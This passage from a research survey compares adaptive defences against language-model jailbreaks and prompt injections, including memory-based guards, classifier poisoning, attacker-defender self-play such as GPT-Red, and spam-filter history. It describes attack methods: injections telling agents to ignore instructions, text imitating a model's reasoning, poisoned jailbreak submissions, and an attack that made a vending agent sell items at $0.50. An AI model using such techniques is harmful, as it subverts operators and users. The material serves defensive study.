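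In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a memory whose entries describe attack strategies. Each entry contains conditions for refusing a request and conditions for allowing a harmless request that looks similar. For a new prompt, the program retrieves the closest entries, a language model discards irrelevant ones, and a guard model uses the rest to decide whether to allow the prompt.

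The team built the guard's memory from five of six attack methods, then tested two copies of the guard on the sixth. One copy had a frozen memory and the other kept learning. The learning copy judged each prompt before learning from it, using feedback from a separate model. The team repeated this, holding out each method in turn, once with ordinary requests and once with tasks for software agents. The table shows some of the results, with the frozen memory first and the learning one second.

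| Method withheld | Setting | Attacks the guard allowed | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording | Requests | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| Persuasive rewording | Agent tasks | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Requests | 32.8% → 20.7% | 2.5% → 3.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Agent tasks | 53.4% → 39.9% | 4.5% → 9.4% |
| PAIR | Requests | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% |

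Overall accuracy clearly improved in 11 of the 12 tests, the exception being PAIR on ordinary requests. But the learning memory still let through many attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo, the program with a strategy library described earlier. AutoDAN-Turbo had written its prompts beforehand against the protected model, so it could not adapt as the memory grew. The test was also easier than real traffic because half the prompts were attacks and each attack came with a matching harmless request. A real defender would have to find or write the harmless examples.

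*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares adding memories with further training. The paper is by a different team from the one behind MemoAttack. Its small defence model looks up the two most similar past attacks and writes a short safety message, which the program puts before the user's prompt. Removing the memory raised the average success rate of familiar attacks on three protected models from 6.5% to 12.8%.

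When the team added prompts from current attacks to the memory, the success rate of an attack method not used in training fell from 14.8% to 4.3% on the smallest protected model, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% on the largest. Further training worked better on the largest model. In a separate test, training the defence model on techniques from newly introduced attacks cut their success rate from 12.5% to 2.3%. A memory can give quick protection while a developer prepares a retrained defence, but these results suggest that it won't always replace retraining.

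Attackers can also try to avoid matching anything in the memory. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a test in which a program kept replacing words in jailbreaks with synonyms. More of the jailbreaks got past the memory lookup, but the system has other checks, and its overall detection rate did not fall.

A defence may also lack the space to keep every past attack. One of the defenders in *CLaaS* (2026) keeps a record of past attacks in its prompt and deletes the oldest entries when the prompt gets too long. An attacker could then return to an old strategy, as the simulated spammer did, and MemoAttack could find such a gap because it occasionally retries retired strategies. Sangfor avoids this problem by training each new classifier on examples of all past threats, though the training set keeps growing as a result. Sangfor's score on the first new threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical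 Chinese, was 97 after the update for that threat and 96 five updates later.

### The cost to harmless requests

The memory that Choi and colleagues built refused more harmless requests by the end of 11 of their 12 tests. The team also fine-tuned the guard model on the examples used to build the memory and tested it on the attack method left out of those examples. The fine-tuned guard refused 17.5–20.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6–5.4% for the memory, but it let through only 0.9% of attacks, compared with 12.7%.

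The difference was larger on two outside collections of harmless prompts that look suspicious. The guard originally refused 16% of one collection and 57% of the other. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 53% and 94%, while a frozen memory lowered them to 9% and 34%. Fine-tuning had apparently made the guard more likely to refuse prompts in general instead of teaching it to recognise particular strategies.

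Retraining need not have this effect. When Peng and colleagues used thousands of ordinary harmless prompts and reset the threshold, refusals rose only slightly. At Sangfor, half of each training batch is harmless, and some of those examples have the same form or topic as the attacks. The company's original classifier wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts, and the update for role-play attacks reduced this to 1.7%. The harmless half of Choi and colleagues' memory also mattered. When they stopped learning from matched pairs, refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.5% to 15.3%.

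Zhang and colleagues measured almost no harm to ordinary use, but they tested this only with maths problems and exam questions. Few of those resemble a jailbreak, so the tests provide little evidence about the honest requests that a broad patch is most likely to affect.

Small increases in false positives can add up over many updates. Suppose each patch wrongly flags another 0.05% of harmless requests, and no two patches flag the same ones. Eight patches would add 0.4%, slightly more than the 0.38% refusal rate that limited where Anthropic could use its earlier classifiers. At Sangfor's pace of 15 threats in two months, with one patch per threat, reaching eight patches would take about a month.

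### Poisoned feedback

A defender that learns from attacks lets attackers supply part of its training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rapid Poison* on a rebuilt version of the *Rapid Response* method, which they say Anthropic uses in its deployed safeguards. Their version used a newer classifier and newer models to write the attack variants that the classifier trains on. With clean data, the classifier recognised three attack strategies with at least 90% accuracy, which supports the original finding that it can learn from generated variants.

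The simulated attacker could only submit working jailbreaks for the defender to collect, and could not change any labels or harmless examples. It wrote the jailbreaks so that they also corrupted the variants generated from them. Each submission produced about three training examples, so 18 poisoned submissions were enough to affect about 1% of the 6,000 examples.

That was enough to cause very specific failures. In one test, the poisoned classifier flagged every harmless multiple-choice question, while the clean one flagged almost none. In another, it flagged 95% of harmless prompts that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned either of two rival assistants. A provider that checked only the classifier's average false positive rate could overlook such a failure.

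Poisoning could also help later jailbreaks get past the classifier. When the attacker added a feature of its choice to these jailbreaks, up to 96% got through, including some that used strategies the defender had just trained the classifier to block. An attacker that works across campaigns would find this an unusually valuable addition to its strategy library, because the defender's own update would have created the weakness.

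Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how the update process worked and that the defender would collect its submissions. Both conditions are harder to meet against a company that keeps its process secret and chooses which examples to use than in an experiment. The small number of submissions is still a concern, because a process designed to learn from one or a few examples gives each one a lot of influence.

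External memories may be easier to protect than a classifier's parameters, partly because people can read and delete individual entries. Choi and colleagues added false entries to their guard's memory, at poisoning rates of up to 20%. When the entries had to pass through the normal learning process, the share of attacks the guard allowed rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, and the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised the refusal rate to 32.1%, but giving unchecked entries much less weight brought it back to 10.8%. The tests did not include an attacker who also knew the guard's instructions and wrote false conditions for allowing harmful requests.

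Other systems delay the use of new material. The program in *From static to adaptive* (2025) first puts new samples in a short-term memory that its detector does not use, and moves only selected ones to permanent storage. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat, partly to keep poisoned examples out. Confirmation alone would not stop the attack that Huang and colleagues tested, because the submitted jailbreaks were genuine and the damage came from the generated variants. The defender would also have to check those variants for wrong labels. Sangfor's software does this during its three-hour checking step, so a defender that skipped the step to patch faster would be easier to poison.

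## Experiments that train attacker and defender together

A developer can train an attacking model alongside the model it wants to protect, rather than waiting for others to attack and learning from those attacks. In this method, called self-play, each model trains against the current version of the other, so the attacks get harder as the defence improves. The rounds of attack and repair that would otherwise follow release happen during training.

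### One round of self-play

The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues repeat the following round many times.

1. The program picks a task, such as searching the web, and one of several defending models to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one email or web page, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a password.
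3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing text that an outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
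7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models according to their rewards.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise win by doing nothing. For example, a model that ignores every email would never obey a malicious one, but it would be useless as an assistant.

For jailbreaks, the equivalent shortcut is to refuse every request. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* by including harmless requests. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles. As attacker, it disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious, and it gets a separate reward for keeping the original intent. As defender, it answers the request, and a judge model then labels whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

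The defender gains points for a safe answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses points for answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. Suppose each of the two parts is worth one point, a value invented for this example, and half the requests are harmful. Three simple defenders would then score as follows.

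| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers everything | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, Liu and colleagues can prove something about where training ought to end. Suppose the judge gives an unsafe answer a reward of −1 and any safe answer, including a plain refusal, a reward r of 0 or more. Let D* be the defender at a Nash equilibrium. Then

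r(x, D*(x)) ≥ 0 for every prompt x,

so the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose that D* gives an unsafe answer to some prompt x. An attacker that always sends x would give the defender a reward of −1, the lowest possible. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward is −1. But the defender could raise that average to at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that the two are at an equilibrium.

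The guarantee depends on three conditions that are hard to meet. First, the judge has to be reliable, because "safe" here means only that the judge called the answer safe. Second, the attacker has to be able to send any prompt. The real attacker is a language model that training keeps close to its starting version, so there are many prompts it will almost never write. Third, training has to reach the equilibrium, and the theorem does not prove that it will.

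The proof also conflicts somewhat with the practical system, because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the practical rewards are designed to discourage. Liu and colleagues treat the extra requirements as limits on which defenders are allowed, but those limits would exclude the defender the proof uses. The argument probably still holds if some allowed defender can refuse harmful prompts and still answer harmless ones, but that assumes much of what the training is meant to achieve.

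Their experiments show that a trained model can fall far short of the guarantee. By the end of training, the defender gave safe answers in nearly 100% of rounds against the attacker it trained with. The team then tested three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 against X-Teaming, a separate program that plans attacks over several turns. X-Teaming succeeded 76–88% of the time before self-play and still succeeded 62–80% of the time afterwards.

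Self-play helped more than training on a fixed set of attacks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the largest of the three models originally gave harmful answers 74% of the time. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it did for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

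GPT-Red works with a computer terminal and a query tool. It saves a draft attack in a file, and the tool inserts the draft into the defender's task, runs the defender and returns a record of the defender's actions. The record often includes comments from judge models and the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write code that tests many variants at once. In one case it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly splitting the remaining possibilities into groups.

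In a smaller run, the team tracked an attacker's success rate against one improving defender. The rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist the current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Early attacks mostly told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later attacks were more elaborate. For example, some imitated the defender's private reasoning, and the defender mistook the text for its own.

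When OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI therefore used a population of defenders, each robust to different attacks, so that GPT-Red had to find the weaknesses of each. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found against one did not always work on the other eight.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on rebuilt scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and human red teamers in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better than an automated search. GPT-Red's training may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also counted human success differently. Nasr and colleagues pooled people's efforts, whereas OpenAI's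 human figure is an average. GPT-5.5, without training as an attacker, roughly matched that average with a single attack and no access to the target. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

Another test was more like a campaign. The attacker had ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, and it could choose their order and use what it learned from one in the next. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

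GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation first, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. As with strategies learned on open models, the target's operator would not see the failed practice attempts.

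### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's prompt injections to the training of GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker attackers for several earlier models. The table shows results for the model without OpenAI's surrounding safeguards. In "direct" attacks, the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks | 0.05% |
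| GPT-Red's new attacks in the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
| Human attacks from the same competition | None |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | 4% (95% on GPT-5.1) |
| Hardest held-out attacks, tasks and domains | 11% to nearly 50% |

The last row best indicates how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. For part of this test, the team sorted a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The team also held out whole sets of tasks and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set. Grading errors and ambiguous cases lower the scores somewhat, but the model still has a lot of room for improvement.

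The under-4% figure is a share of attempts, so an attacker that can keep trying would probably achieve a larger share of its goals. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) adds that such percentages come from OpenAI's own test environments and do not measure the probability of a breach in real use.

OpenAI checked whether the model had become safer just by doing less. It found no loss of ordinary capabilities and no general tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

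GPT-5.6 Sol was very resistant to prompt injections, which self-play had covered heavily, but did much worse on the cyberattack jailbreaks described earlier. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, on attacks spread over several turns and on attacks hidden in images. Jailbreaks may simply be harder to stop than prompt injections, so the difference in results doesn't prove that coverage was the cause, but it is what one would expect if self-play mostly protects against what the attacker practised.

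### Academic co-training and the loss of variety

OpenAI's results don't show how much each part of the method contributed to GPT-5.6. Academic experiments use far smaller models, but they can remove one part at a time.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to two features of Self-RedTeam. First, it uses the same parameters for both roles. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks is hardly a safe defender, so their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models. Second, Self-RedTeam gives the two roles exactly opposite rewards. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one and help with it, or mistake a harmless request for a harmful one and deflect it.

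AdvGame also uses a different kind of judge, which picks the better of two answers, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them individually.

The table gives the success rates of three adaptive attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR and TAP generate readable prompts, while GCG searches for a string of characters that is often meaningless.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
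|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame did far better against the readable attacks, which its attacker had practised, and slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against the unreadable ones. It also made some models less likely to help. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.8% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks before AdvGame and 69.9% after it.

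When Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame, most of the defender's improvement remained without an attacker that improved during training. Using a less reliable judge weakened the defender more. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time against the original model and 8.5% of the time against the full AdvGame defender. The rate was 16.6% with an attacker that rewrote requests but never got better at it, and 30.8% with a judge that scored answers one at a time. The theorem's condition about the judge therefore seems to matter in practice too.

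Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, ran a similar experiment at Microsoft with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. For each goal, GRPO collects a group of attempts and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four attacks score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the rest have −0.58. Training therefore discourages the other three strategies, including any that might have worked after a little refinement, and the formula doesn't reward the attacker for keeping alternatives.

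The attacker came to rely on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies that keep a model's choice of words unpredictable. One made the attacks slightly more varied but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. An attacker can keep rewording the same strategy, so the researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly, much as He and colleagues did with their novelty reward.

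This loss of variety may have left the defender vulnerable to some attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a set of older jailbreaks shared online, it cut the rate only from 39.3% to 24.0%, while AdvGame cut it to 10.3%. The two papers used different graders, but the graders gave the untrained model similar scores on this set, so the difference between the defenders is probably real.

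A stronger attacker produced a safer defender, but one that answered fewer harmless requests. When the team replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with one twice the size, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, and the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

Self-play can avoid the narrowing seen with GRPO. In Self-RedTeam, which uses a different algorithm, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the defender kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses another method for models that read images. The attacker transfers the structure of a successful attack to a failed one from another family, and the defender retrains on an archive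 of every successful attack so far. Against a fixed defender, this recombination raised the attack success rate on one test from 39% to as much as 79%.

### Whether the trained model can then stay fixed

Self-play stops when the developer releases the model, which makes the developer the leader in a Stackelberg game again.

One of OpenAI's experiments comes close to testing what happens when only the attacker keeps learning. Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and the defender at several points in a self-play run and matched them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking any given defender, so a defender that stopped learning became easier to break as the attacker kept training. Outside attackers don't have OpenAI's computing power or its access to the defender, so they would presumably improve more slowly, but a fixed defender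 would still become easier for them to break.

Others can also train their own attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues built one from a public 14-billion-parameter model and trained it against GPT-4.1. The attacker succeeded on 82–93% of goals against three small models it hadn't encountered in training. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, which limits misuse of that very capable attacker but doesn't stop others from using the general method.

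The best reason to expect lasting protection is that different attackers may find the same strategies. Outside researchers published the attack that imitates a model's reasoning at about the same time as GPT-Red found it independently. If this is typical, a developer with the strongest attacker will usually find a strategy early enough to train against it. One example isn't enough to tell how typical it is, and the comparison leaves out strategies that outsiders find but don't publish.

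New attacks have kept appearing. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a class of prompt injections that spread like a computer worm, with agents copying them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw this only in simulations. Its stated remedy is to train future models against such attacks, which leaves the parameters of models already in use unchanged.

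OpenAI does not treat self-play as a substitute for later updates. It retrained its browser agent after internal red teaming uncovered a new class of injection, and in the GPT-5.6 system card it committed to automated red teaming during deployment. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and against the company's latest attackers.

A trained attacker could make those updates faster. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red follows guidance well when given a few examples or a description of a strategy. A developer that learns of a new attack could therefore have GPT-Red generate variants for retraining, as *Rapid Response* did with other models for a classifier. Nobody has yet published how long it takes to go from the first report of an attack to a retrained model in service, or how well such a model resists the original attacker's later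 attempts.

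## The record of spam filtering

Email providers have worked on both problems for more than twenty years. They retrain their filters as spammers adapt, and researchers have kept enough old spam and filters to measure how long a filter stays effective.

Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007. Microsoft trained its first spam filters on mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, then left them unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam throughout, because few people used such filters and spammers had little reason to avoid these words. This changed as filters spread. Graham-Cumming reported in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers seemed to have noticed statistical filters such as the free program POPFile and had started to respond.

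### Disguised words, added words and pictures

Some spammers disguised the words that gave them away. They wrote "vi@gra", or put invisible code in the middle of a word so that the recipient saw the whole word but the filter received only fragments. In 2003, 5% of spam at Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, replaced letters with numeric codes. Honest senders almost never do this, so it was easy to detect, and spammers had dropped it by 2004. Splitting words with invisible code was harder to detect because there are many ways to do it, and its share of Hotmail's spam rose from 7% in 2003 to 15% in 2004. Spammers were tracking what worked and changing their methods accordingly, as a learning attacker does.

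Other spammers added innocent words, as Dalvi and colleagues had simulated. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter, which adjusts the weights of all the words together, missed 31% less spam. They set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes.

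The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The number in brackets is how many test messages the spammer must send to find those words.

| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares ordinary writing with old spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words and keeps the first that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests words and keeps the best | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

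A spammer who could test the filters could fool the more accurate one more easily, because it gave a few words very large weights. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, since spammers had already overused them. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through. The spammer can reuse the same list of words with any message, as a jailbreaker can reuse a template with any request.

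When a simulated spammer added up to 100 words per message from such lists, the filters blocked between 63% and almost 100% less spam. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on some of the altered messages, and the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. They found no other effective remedy. The simulated spammer used the same word lists before and after the retraining, but a real one could look for a new list. Finding a list took only 3,000 to 4,000 test messages in the version of the attack that needed fewer of them. Retraining therefore makes the spammer repeat the search but does not prevent the next attack.

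Spammers could also put their text in a picture, where a word-based filter could not read it. Kaspersky, a Russian security company that sells spam filters, described the method's history in its report on 2006. Spammers tried it in 2003 and 2004, but it was unpopular because making a different image for each message took too many resources. In 2005 they concentrated on sending messages faster than filters could react. By 2006 most filters reacted too quickly for that, so spammers returned to images and improved them.

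Spam with animated images appeared in late August 2006, peaked in September and October, and declined sharply from late November. *The Spammers Strike Back* (Seltzer, 2006) reported in early November that much more spam was getting past filters that had been fairly reliable. Filter developers learned to recognise images with a lot of text and few colours, and to group similar images from one mailing. Spammers then distorted their images so much that recipients had trouble reading them. Jailbreaks can also fail because the model has trouble reading the disguised request, as the Base64 attack usually did on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

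### Which tricks disappeared

SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, has several hundred rules that each check for one trick. Every rule that matches adds points to a message's score, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Because the rules are public and dated, researchers can follow individual tricks over the years.

In 2006 Pu and Webb followed 495 of these rules in a large archive of spam. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, Pu and Webb found that 48% of the tricks died out or nearly did, 13% persisted despite the filters, and 39% fluctuated or showed mixed patterns. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study with 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007 and found that 51% died out, 31% persisted, and 18% showed a mixed pattern. In both studies, about half the tricks disappeared within a few years. The share that persisted differed much more,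 possibly because Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method and Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own.

A trick can disappear for reasons unrelated to filtering, so it matters whether its decline came after filters began to target it. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. They used only the rules that examine the message itself, without blocklists. The table gives the share of spam that used a trick before and after SpamAssassin added a rule for it.

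| Trick | Rule added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty imitation of an Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer introduces itself by a numeric address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Most of the tricks that the rules targeted became less common after the release. This doesn't prove that SpamAssassin caused every decline. For example, the use of web-page code to disguise words began to fall at the end of 2003, months before SpamAssassin had a rule for it, so something else, perhaps other filters, must have started that decline.

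Five of the ten tricks whose use grew most after detection concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving mail server. Spammers were moving to botnets, which are networks of infected, remotely controlled computers, and many of those computers gave a numeric or incomplete name. These tricks probably spread because botnets were useful enough to outweigh the risk of detection. Finding another way to send millions of messages costs far more than rewriting a subject line.

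Spammers can also return to old tricks. The 2007 release best matched more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. By 2010 its share was rising again. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed that the newer 2009 release was worse at detecting their old methods. Each new release they tested had dropped between 122 and 347 of the previous release's rules. They recommend combining old and new filters, which would also counter the swings in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation.

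### How quickly an old filter fails

The same experiment shows that a filter misses much of the later spam if nobody updates its rules. Guerra and colleagues grouped the messages by which releases caught them. One group made up more than a third of the collection and almost half of the 2010 spam. The 2004 release caught 2% of this group and the 2005 release caught 22%, while the 2007 and 2009 releases caught at least 99%.

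Some spammers did not adapt. About a fifth of the spam in 2010 belonged to a group that even the 2003 release mostly caught, perhaps because it advertised drugs without disguising their names. An old defence can therefore stop many attacks while failing completely against attackers who learn. Its average success rate depends largely on what share of the attacks comes from those who learn.

A filter that learns from examples can stay effective longer than handwritten rules. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained a filter on a month of one person's mail and tested it on later mail. They measured the chance that the filter would rate a random legitimate message ("ham") as more spam-like than a random spam message. For one recipient, the chance was 0.02% with fresh training data, 0.2% with data about six months old, and 0.1% with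 data about seven months old. For a second recipient, it rose from 0.015% to 0.025% over about ten months, a difference within the margin of error.

These filters still worked well by most standards, so a lack of retraining does not always ruin a defence. But spammers had little reason to try to beat two people's private filters. Hotmail was a much more valuable target, and spammers could open accounts there to test their messages. Microsoft's researchers found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Some new techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted within a week of Hotmail deploying them. Tests on stored attacks can therefore greatly overestimate how long a defence will last once attackers can probe it. Leading AI models are more like Hotmail than a private filter, because they are valuable targets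 and attackers can test attacks on them.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack also found that when they combined new spam with honest mail only a month or two older, the filter blocked far more honest mail. It had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam, using clues such as dates, server names and software versions. Removing these clues largely solved the problem. An AI developer that trains a classifier on this week's jailbreaks and last year's harmless prompts could make the same mistake.

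Their tests also suggest that the text of a message became outdated faster than its headers, which record how it was sent. This fits the evidence from SpamAssassin that spammers change their wording more readily than their delivery methods.

### How large mail services keep up

By 2007 Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers each day to label a message from their own mail as spam or legitimate. This solved much of the problem of detecting attacks that got through, which Piet and colleagues found difficult for jailbreaks. People who receive spam don't want it and have a reason to report it, but a person who jailbreaks a chatbot wants the harmful answer, so the only user certain to know about the attack won't report it. Prompt injection is closer to spam because its victim is the user, but that user may never notice the hidden instructions.

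Fresh labels are useful only if the provider can act on them quickly. Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour.

Providers also filter messages by sender. They share blocklists of internet addresses that have sent spam, and in 2007 most lists changed every hour. Some spammers responded by sending tens of millions of messages from an address before the next update. Others rented infected home computers, which one botnet operator offered for $3 each per month. Later standards let providers check that a message came from the domain it named. Spammers adopted one of these standards, SenderID, sooner than most legitimate senders did, because they could register a new domain and pass the check. SenderID still stopped them from impersonating domains with good reputations.

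A large service also has the advantage of seeing mail sent to millions of people. It can match an advertisement against thousands of other copies and against mail sent to trap accounts that no honest sender would write to. The spammer then has to vary every copy as well as find wording that passes the filter, which is why spammers needed a different image for each message in 2006. An AI company can similarly look for one attack strategy across many accounts, but an attacker who needs only one answer leaves much less to match.

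Spammers can also poison a filter's training data, as Huang and colleagues' simulated attacker did with jailbreaks. In a dictionary attack, they send messages full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Nelson tested this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, and found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make it unusable. A more targeted attack could keep a particular email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

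Spammers have also tried to corrupt defences in practice. Over three months in 2010, the Rustock botnet sent spam linking to 13.6 million different domains. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) attributes this number to a campaign to fill blocklists with millions of useless entries.

The risk of blocking legitimate mail also limits fast updates, and companies can understate that risk. Microsoft's *Today is my six year mark* (2010), a post by one of its spam specialists, gives the example of a vendor that promises at most one false positive per 25,000 messages. If ten in every eleven messages are spam, only about 2,270 of the 25,000 are legitimate. The vendor can then keep its promise while blocking one legitimate message in 2,270, eleven times the rate a customer might expect.

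### From a phishing page's first victim to a warning

Few spam records show when an attack first succeeded, so most cannot be used to measure the full patch time. Phishing provides a better measurement. In a phishing attack, a criminal sends people to a fake website that imitates a bank or other company and collects their passwords.

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured visits to phishing pages using a large financial company's records. Many phishing pages load images or other files from the real company's website, so the company could see visits to those pages in its own records. From October 2018 to September 2019, the team recorded 4.8 million visitors, excluding the automated programs that security companies use to inspect phishing pages.

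On average, 21 hours passed between a phishing page's first and last victim. Security organisations detected the attack about nine hours after the first victim arrived. Browser warnings peaked seven hours later, about 16 hours after the first victim, when most of the attack was over.

Faster browser warnings would have helped with the 38% of visits that came after detection, but the other 62% had already taken place. At least 7.4% of the visitors later suffered fraud.

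Averages also hide the most damaging attacks. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and some pages stayed online for as long as nine months and deceived tens of thousands of people. Many phishing pages avoid detection by showing a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security company's program. Criminals can buy ready-made phishing kits that include such techniques, so a beginner can benefit from what others have learned. A shared library of jailbreak strategies could help beginners in the same way.

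The team could detect only pages that loaded something from the real site or sent victims back to it. Its data covered 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated the company. More careful criminals may have copied every file to their own servers, and the figures don't measure how quickly anyone found those pages.

### Banks, botnets and the cost of a sale

A defender can attack the business behind spam instead of trying to detect every message. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases. They focused on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

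Researchers traced one advertisement for medicines from start to finish. A botnet sent the email, which linked to a nine-day-old Russian domain. A computer in China directed the visitor to a site hosted in Brazil, and a server in Turkey took the order. A bank in Azerbaijan received the payment, and the tablets arrived from India ten days later.

Spammers had learned to replace most parts of such a chain. When mail operators closed the badly configured servers that relayed spam, spammers moved to botnets. When defenders blocked the advertised links, spammers sent visitors through other sites. They also paid extra for hosts that ignored complaints, or spread a site over thousands of infected computers so that shutting one down made little difference.

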